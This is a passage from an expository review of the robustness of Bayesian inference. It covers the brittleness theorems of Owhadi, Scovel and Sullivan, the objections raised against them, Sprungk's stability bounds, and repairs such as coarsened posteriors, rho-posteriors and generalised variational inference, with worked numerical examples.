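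Howard-Snyder and colleagues blame a wrong model, because a few sites in their simulations mutated very quickly and even the most general model in MrBayes could not reproduce this. As a result, the program favoured trees with too few mutations. A bootstrap method was better calibrated but still imperfect. Their own method starts from the trees that need the fewest mutations and adds repeated mutations on neighbouring branches. This method was the most accurate, but they chose its main setting using the true trees from the simulations, and the true trees of real viruses are unknown. They report that estimating the setting from the data gave similar results in a preliminary version.

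Checking the coverage of whole trees has been harder. In a large analysis, every tree in the posterior sample may be different, so researchers can't estimate a tree's probability by counting how often it appears. Klawitter and Drummond (2026), in *Bayesian credible sets for phylogenetic tree topologies with applications to coverage analysis*, instead estimate it from the clades the tree contains. Researchers can then construct a 95% credible set of trees, use simulations to test how often it includes the true tree, and check whether a tree favoured by one model falls within another model's credible set.

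## The theorem that tiny changes to a model can reverse the posterior

The models of DNA change that produced conflicting trees were visibly different, so biologists could compare them. It would be worse if two models gave opposite answers from the same data and nobody could tell them apart in practice. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015) show in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* that most standard models of continuous data can be paired with another model in this way. They call this extreme sensitivity "brittleness".

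They start with a problem in which small errors in the prior and the model barely change the posterior. A bag contains 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the other 101 are fair. A coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row. The probability that it is the unfair coin is 1/(1 + 101 × 2⁻¹⁰) = 0.91. Now suppose the other 101 coins actually land heads 49% of the time, but the analyst believes that they are fair and that the bag holds 100 coins in total. The correct probability is then 0.925 and the analyst's is 0.912. With more tosses, even an analyst who thought the bag held a million coins would identify the unfair coin, giving it a probability of 99.9% after 30 heads in a row.

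A precise reading on a continuous scale always has a tiny probability, so an error that is negligible in absolute terms can change that probability by a factor of a billion. Bayes' rule depends on such factors. With a fair coin, a small error cannot change the probability of either outcome by a large factor, because both probabilities are large.

### Two theorems

Suppose the data are n independent measurements, each known to lie within δ of a recorded value xᵢ. The model gives a distribution μ_θ for each parameter value θ. The analyst has a prior for θ and wants to know a quantity Φ of the true distribution, such as its mean or the probability that a measurement exceeds a threshold. A perturbed model replaces each μ_θ with a distribution less than ε away in total variation distance. Let L and U be the lower and upper limits of the posterior means of Φ that perturbed models can give for the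 same data.

The first theorem assumes that the largest probability any μ_θ gives to an interval of half-width δ goes to zero as δ does. Then for every ε > 0 there is a δ₀ > 0 such that, for all δ < δ₀, all n and all possible data,

L ≤ inf Φ(μ_θ) and U ≥ sup Φ(μ_θ),

where the infimum and supremum cover the values that the original prior treats as possible. If Φ could be anything from 0 to 1, some perturbed model gives a posterior mean as close to 0 or to 1 as we like, and others give everything in between.

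More data do not help, because δ₀ does not depend on n. Removing the probability from a small interval around one observation makes the whole data set practically impossible under a given value of θ. The change to the model therefore only needs to be as large as that interval's probability. If the densities never exceed 2 and the analyst records each value to within 0.001, that probability is at most 0.004.

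*Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) proves a second theorem for an analyst who specifies the prior only partly. The analyst wants to estimate the mean of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, and specifies a joint prior for only its first k moments, the averages of X, X², …, Xᵏ. If this joint prior has a density, the lowest and highest posterior means among all complete priors that agree with it tend to 0 and 1 as δ goes to zero. This holds for every k, and the speed of convergence does not depend on n.

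The case k = 1 shows how this can happen. Suppose the mean q has a uniform prior and the analyst observes a value near 0.5. For each q below 0.99, the model puts probability q on 1 and the rest on 0. For each q above 0.99, it puts probability 2(1 − q) on 0.5 and the rest on 1. Each distribution has mean q, so the prior for the mean is still uniform, with average 0.5. But the observation is impossible if q is below 0.99, and the posterior mean is 0.993.

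Specifying more moments leaves less freedom to do this. For a single observation and a uniform prior on the first k moments, Owhadi and colleagues give the bound

U ≥ 1 − 4e(2kδ/e)^(1/(2k+1)).

This bound guarantees a posterior mean of 0.9 for some prior only if δ is as small as about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ when k = 2 and 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ when k = 10. The bound is loose, since the example with k = 1 needed no special precision. Still, Owhadi and colleagues read it as suggesting that, at a fixed precision, brittleness disappears if the analyst specifies enough moments.

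### A gap at the data point

The example for the first theorem needs only one observation, x = 0.5. Model A has a parameter θ with a uniform prior between 0 and 1 and mixes two densities on that interval. With probability θ, X comes from a density proportional to x^b, where b = 1/(1 − θ). Otherwise it comes from a density proportional to (1 − x)^a, where a = 1/θ.

Most of the probability is near x = 0 when θ is near 0, and near x = 1 when θ is near 1. The analyst wants to estimate the mean of X, whose prior and posterior means are both 0.5 by symmetry.

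Model B differs from model A only when θ is below 0.999. For those θ, it multiplies the density by 10⁻⁹ inside a narrow gap around 0.5 and rescales the density outside the gap so that the total probability is still 1. Model A's density at 0.5 is never above 0.75, so if the gap is one millionth wide, the two models differ by less than one millionth in total variation for every θ. The prior mean of X is still about 0.5.

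If the measurement is precise enough to fall entirely inside the gap, the posterior weight of a range of θ is the integral of the prior times the density over that range.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of θ below 0.999 | 0.42 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Weight of θ from 0.999 to 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Posterior probability that θ is at least 0.999 | 0.0001% | 99.9% |
| Posterior mean of X | 0.500 | 0.998 |

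Under model A, the observation is very unlikely if θ is near 1. Under model B, it is still very unlikely for those values, but even less likely for every other value of θ. A third model that cuts the gap for every θ above 0.001 instead would give a posterior mean near 0.

### The trade-off with learning

Model B works by making the data almost impossible for most values of θ. Owhadi and colleagues therefore ask what happens if the analyst rules this out. In their second example, X lies between 0 and 1, and the analyst wants to know the probability that it is at least 3/4. The analyst specifies only that the mean of X is 3/8 on average over the prior. To rule out models like B, the example requires every distribution under consideration to give the observed data a probability between 1/α and α times some reference value.

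Before the data, the highest possible prior mean for this quantity is 1/2. A prior reaches it by giving probability 1/2 to a distribution concentrated at 3/4 and 1/2 to one concentrated at 0. We can now add a negligible amount of probability near the observations to each distribution, so that the data have α times the reference probability under the first and 1/α times under the second. The posterior mean is then

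α/(α + 1/α) = 1/(1 + 1/α²),

and Owhadi and colleagues show that no prior in the class exceeds this as δ goes to zero. The bound is 0.8 for α = 2 and 0.99 for α = 10. With α = 1 it stays at 1/2, but then all the distributions give the data the same probability, so the data teach the analyst nothing. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness are antagonistic.

Limiting the change in each observation's probability separately gives a much weaker bound. If the probability of each of n observations can change by a factor of γ either way, the bound becomes 1/(1 + γ^(−2n)).

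| Observations | Upper bound, γ = 1.01 | Upper bound, γ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.88 | above 0.9999999 |
| 1,000 | above 0.9999999 | practically 1 |

So an analyst who knows every probability to within 1% can still get almost any answer from 1,000 observations, if all the errors favour the same conclusion. This limits what the analyst can guarantee, but the trade-off applies to someone who bounds only the size of the errors. In an ordinary Gaussian model, the probability of the data also varies enormously with the parameter, and the analyst can safely learn from that variation if the model has its pattern right.

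### Is a gap at the data a fair test?

One objection is that nobody would have proposed model B before seeing the data. If the analyst had to choose the gap's position in advance, the chance of an observation falling in it would be less than one in a million. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Comments on “When Bayesian Inference Shatters”?* compares the method to praying for a miracle, generating a million random digits, and then choosing a prior under which exactly those digits are evidence for God.

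Owhadi and colleagues answer that the worst prior always depends on the data in global sensitivity analysis, also called robust Bayesian inference. This established method takes the data as given and finds the range of posterior answers over a class of priors. Rejecting model B because it depends on the data would therefore mean rejecting the method. They also argue that critics cannot object only to priors that depend on the data too much, because it is hard to define "too much" without using the brittleness itself as the criterion. This is a fair defence of the theorem as a statement about global sensitivity analysis, but it does not settle whether an analyst can learn anything from such a worst case about the model they actually chose.

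Another objection is that the observed data are very improbable under model B, but this does not apply to the worst priors in the trade-off example. The data's density under model A is about 840,000 times their density under model B, so a Bayesian who gave the two models equal prior probability would end up almost certain of model A and report a posterior mean of 0.5000006. In the trade-off example with α = 2, however, the worst prior gives the data 1.25 times the reference probability on average, so comparing how well the priors predicted the data would favour the worst one. Owhadi and colleagues describe such priors as directions of instability rather than isolated pathologies, and say that they become more numerous as data accumulate.

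The statistician Christian Hennig suggested limiting how abruptly densities can change, which would rule out narrow gaps. If no density near the observation could change faster than 10 per unit of x, a gap that fell from a height of 0.75 to zero would have to remove about 5.6% of the total probability. The analyst would need to know that the true density is this smooth, but that is reasonable to believe in many applications.

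Critics also object to measuring closeness by total variation, because it ignores ratios of probabilities. In *When Bayesian Inference Shatters*, a blog post for non-specialists, Owhadi and Scovel reply that discrete data can show whether two distributions are close in total variation but not in Kullback–Leibler divergence. They add that this divergence is infinite for most pairs of Gaussian distributions on functions, by the Feldman–Hájek theorem.

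Switching to Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data distributions would not exclude model B anyway. With a gap one millionth wide, the divergence of B from A is at most 0.000016 nats for any θ, because the log ratio is large only for data with very little probability. As a LessWrong commenter noted, a narrower gap makes the divergence as small as we like. Another commenter proposed measuring distance by the largest log ratio between two models' probabilities for any data, which a narrower gap does not reduce.

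Nobody in the LessWrong thread answered a question about whether brittleness had ever occurred in realistic practice. In the comments on their post, Owhadi and Scovel say many applied researchers have told them about posteriors that changed drastically after slight changes to the prior, but that people rarely publish such failures.

### Treating the data as random

Owhadi and Scovel (2014), in *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference*, draw the data at random from the true distribution instead of choosing the worst case. They ask whether a small change to the prior, or to that distribution, usually leads to a similar posterior when n is large. They find that this kind of robustness can also fail, for a different reason.

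The earlier example had a prior that excludes every mean above 4, a true mean of 5, and measurements with variance 1. Its posterior concentrates just below 4. A second prior is the same except that it moves one millionth of its probability to the value 5, so the total variation distance between the priors is one millionth. After 100 measurements, the likelihood at 5 is typically about e⁵⁰ times the likelihood at 4. This far outweighs the small prior probability of 5, so the second posterior puts almost all its probability on 5.

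Hennig, commenting on Owhadi and Scovel's blog post *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference–An Update*, did not find this remarkable. He argued that an analyst who thinks 5 is possible would never use the first prior, and that Bayesians can avoid priors that look silly. Owhadi and Scovel agreed that if the parameter space is bounded and closed, and the model is right, a prior that gives some probability to every neighbourhood is robust in this sense. But they gave two cases where avoiding silly priors is not enough. In an unbounded space, any prior gives some neighbourhoods less than one millionth of its probability, and a tiny change to the prior can remove all the probability from one of them. And if the model is wrong, even a smooth prior gives the true distribution no probability, so a tiny addition changes where the posterior ends up.

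The addition in the wrong-model case is an improvement, so this kind of sensitivity is not a reason to distrust the second prior. The reverse change is dangerous, because an approximation then drops the region that contains the truth. Owhadi and Scovel's practical concern is with analyses that apply Bayes' rule repeatedly, such as a climate model that uses each posterior as the next prior. Analysts usually approximate such posteriors with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which simulates draws from them, and its standard guarantees are in total variation. An approximation could be very close in total variation and still lose a small region that later data would have shown to be right. Controlling the error in Kullback–Leibler divergence would be enough to prevent this, but it generally requires tracking densities, which is very hard with many unknowns.

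Owhadi and Scovel recommend coarser models when information is limited. Rounding the data to a fixed precision makes robust priors possible, but the posterior may no longer converge exactly to the truth.

### Conditions for a stable posterior

Limiting the ratio between two priors or two models does guarantee similar posteriors. Suppose the ratio of two prior densities is always between 1/c and c. Before normalization, the posterior weight of any set of parameter values then changes by a factor of at most c, as does the weight of its complement, so the posterior odds change by a factor of at most c². With c = 1.1, a posterior probability of 90% could become anything from 88% to 92%, whatever the data. The same holds if two models give the whole data set probabilities within a factor c of each other for every θ. This is a demanding condition, because a factor of c for each observation can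 compound to cⁿ over n observations. Two Gaussian priors with even slightly different variances fail the condition on priors, because their density ratio has no upper limit.

Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proves results under weaker conditions. Scale the likelihood so that its highest value is 1, and let Z be its average over the prior. Moving a small amount of prior probability then changes both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule by at most that amount, which gives

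(distance between posteriors) ≤ (2/Z) × (distance between priors),

with both distances in total variation. Sprungk has similar bounds for other distances. The Hellinger distance between two distributions compares the square roots of their densities, and the Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other.

| Distance | What the theorem for a changed prior requires |
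|---|---|
| Total variation | The likelihood has an upper limit |
| Hellinger | The same, and the change in the prior is less than Z/2 |
| Kullback–Leibler | The same kind of limits, and both priors give probability zero to the same events |
| Wasserstein | Distances between parameter values have an upper limit, the likelihood cannot change too fast, and the change in the prior is small |

These theorems do not contradict the brittleness results, because the total variation bound applies to a change of prior with the likelihood held fixed. When the likelihood changes, Sprungk measures the change by the absolute difference in log-likelihood, averaged over the prior. Model B lowers the log-likelihood by about 20.7 for 99.9% of the prior, so it is far from model A by this measure. Sprungk extends a result by Andrew Stuart (2010) that also concerns the likelihood. Stuart showed that, for Gaussian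 priors and Gaussian noise, small errors in the data or in the computed predictions for each parameter value cause proportionately small errors in the posterior.

The constant 2/Z can be very large. For Gaussian measurements with variance 1 and N(0, 1) priors, typical data give the following values.

| Unknowns | Measurements of each | 2/Z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 330 |
| 10 | 100 | 3 × 10¹² |
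| 100 | 1 | 10³⁷ |

With 100 unknowns, the theorem gives a useful bound only if the two priors differ by less than about 10⁻³⁷. The actual change in the posterior is usually much smaller than the bound, but not always. For example, one unknown with an N(0, 1) prior and a measurement of 5 has a posterior mean of 2.5. If the analyst moves one thousandth of the prior probability to the single value 5, that value gets 42% of the posterior probability and the mean rises to 3.6.

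This is the subject of local sensitivity analysis, which asks how fast the posterior changes as a prior begins to move towards an alternative. If we mix a prior π with a small share of another prior q, the posterior mean of Φ initially changes at the rate

(Z_q/Z_π) × (posterior mean under q − posterior mean under π),

where Z_q and Z_π are the average likelihoods under the two priors. The rate is large if the alternative predicted the data much better and leads to a different answer. Owhadi and colleagues cite a 1995 result by Gustafson and Wasserman that such sensitivities can grow without limit as data accumulate, even for changes measured in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Sprungk explains why this is compatible with the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. That theorem applies to any one prior that covers the truth, but for every sample size there are nearby priors that leave out a small region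 around it.

For an unknown curve, total variation is often useless for comparing priors, because any two mutually singular priors are at the maximum distance of 1. The two priors with variances 1/i² and 1.1025/i² are an example. Sprungk therefore recommends the Wasserstein distance, which puts those two priors at most 0.064 apart. *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* (2025) notes that other researchers have used Sprungk's Wasserstein theorem to bound the error of posteriors computed with a generative neural network.

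### Conditioning on approximate data

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, assume that the model describes ideal data and that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version. Their coarsened posterior conditions on the ideal data being close to the observed data, rather than equal to them. If "close" means within 0.01, a gap one millionth wide hardly matters, because it removes only about 0.005% of the probability that the model gives to that range.

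Their main version measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of data and gives the allowed divergence an exponential prior with mean 1/c. The coarsened posterior is then approximately the ordinary one with n replaced by

1/(1/n + 1/c).

This amounts to a learning rate that falls as n grows, so the data never count for more than c observations.

In Miller and Dunson's example, a laboratory tests whether an outcome has probability exactly 1/2. The alternative hypothesis puts a uniform prior on the probability, and each hypothesis has a prior probability of 50%. The experimenters expect errors to shift the observed frequency by about 0.02, which gives c = 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1,250. The table shows the posterior probability of exactly 1/2 when the observed frequency is 51% or 56%.

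| Trials | Ordinary, 51% | Coarsened, 51% | Ordinary, 56% | Coarsened, 56% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89% | 88% | 80% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 94% | 2% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 96% | practically 0% | 0.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.00005% | 96% | practically 0% | 0.4% |

With 100,000 trials, the ordinary posterior rejects the hypothesis because of a discrepancy that the experimenters expected from errors alone. The coarsened posterior does not reject the hypothesis for that discrepancy, but still rejects it at 56%.

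The method also helps when counting groups in data. Miller and Dunson simulated data from two skewed groups and fitted a mixture of Gaussians. As n grew, the ordinary posterior kept adding groups to fit the skewness, while the coarsened posterior settled on two.

The disadvantage is that the posterior stops narrowing. However many trials the laboratory runs, its uncertainty about the probability stays at about ±0.014, even if there was no corruption. The approximation also loses some of the protection. For the single observation in the gap example, it multiplies the log-likelihood by 1,250/1,251, so the posterior mean is still nearly 1. Only the version that lets the values shift would correct that.

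### Limiting the influence of one observation

Khribch and Alquier (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors*, instead limit how much any observation can count. Ordinary Bayesian inference compares two parameter values by the logarithm of their density ratio r, which has no limit. A rho-posterior uses

ψ(r) = (√r − 1)/(√r + 1),

which always lies between −1 and 1. For ratios near 1, 4ψ(r) is almost the same as log r. For the ratio of 10⁻⁹ in the gap example, log r is −20.7 but 4ψ(r) is only −4.

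Baraud and Birgé introduced the rho-posterior in 2020, but it was impractical because scoring each parameter value required a worst-case comparison with all the others. Khribch and Alquier replace the worst case with a weighted average, which they can approximate with standard optimisation methods. At the setting their theorems use, changing one observation, or the density the model gives it, changes the posterior odds by a factor of at most 1.65. The posterior mean in the gap example therefore stays at about 0.5. The same limit applies to an observation that should be decisive, so the analyst learns less from it.

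Their main guarantee is that, with high probability, the average squared Hellinger distance between the true distribution and draws from the posterior is at most 104 times the squared distance from the true distribution to the closest distribution in the model, plus terms that shrink like log(n)/n. It holds for any kind of misspecification, but the constants are large. The squared distance cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee is uninformative unless the closest distribution's squared distance is below about 0.01. Even with a correct model and one parameter, it typically takes several thousand observations for the bound to fall below 1.

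The method did much better in simulations than these constants suggest. Khribch and Alquier fitted a smooth curve to 200 points, some with very large errors. When the share of such points rose from zero to 10%, the average squared error of the ordinary Bayesian estimate rose from near zero to over 2, while that of the rho-posterior rose only from 0.07 to 0.14. On two real data sets with artificially corrupted labels, the method was about as accurate as Huber regression, a long-established robust method. These experiments are evidence that it protects against outliers, but Khribch and Alquier did not test it on models with small hidden flaws like the gap.

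### Limiting the influence of the prior

The third repair deals with a prior that excludes the truth. Bayes' rule balances the total loss against the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior. This divergence is infinite for any distribution Q that gives probability to a region the prior rules out, so the posterior always gives that region zero probability. Generalised variational inference allows other divergences, as well as other losses and a restricted choice of Q. *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification* studies divergences with an upper limit, such as total variation, which never exceeds 1.

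With such a divergence, the penalty for departing from the prior is bounded, while the total loss from staying at a wrong value grows with n. The paper proves that the posterior then concentrates on the values with the smallest loss, whatever the prior. The excess loss shrinks at any rate slower than 1/n. This requires the average loss to converge as data accumulate and to separate good values from bad ones, and the allowed choices of Q must include distributions concentrated at a single point.

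The paper applies this to an example by Diaconis and Freedman, in which an analyst estimates the centre of a symmetric distribution of unknown shape. Under a natural-looking prior, the ordinary posterior can oscillate forever between two wrong values, one on each side of the true centre. The paper argues that using a bounded divergence would make the posterior converge to the centre. However, its proof assumes that the loss has a lower limit. If the shape is unrestricted, the loss has no such limit, because tall, narrow peaks at the observations can make the likelihood arbitrarily large. The result therefore seems to need some limit on how peaked the distribution can be.

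A posterior that converges despite its prior can still give poor intervals. For example, one unknown might have an N(0, 1) prior and 100 measurements with variance 1 and average 0.5. If the divergence is total variation, the two terms have equal weight and Q is unrestricted, each unit of probability moved to 0.5 increases the divergence by 1 and reduces the total loss by 50 times the squared distance moved. The best Q therefore leaves the prior unchanged within 0.14 of 0.5 and moves all other probability to exactly 0.5. This puts about 90% of the posterior on a single value, although the measurements leave a standard error of 0.1. The paper suggests multiplying the divergence by a constant times √n to prevent such over-concentration, but a constant of 1 would still leave 69% of the posterior at exactly 0.5.
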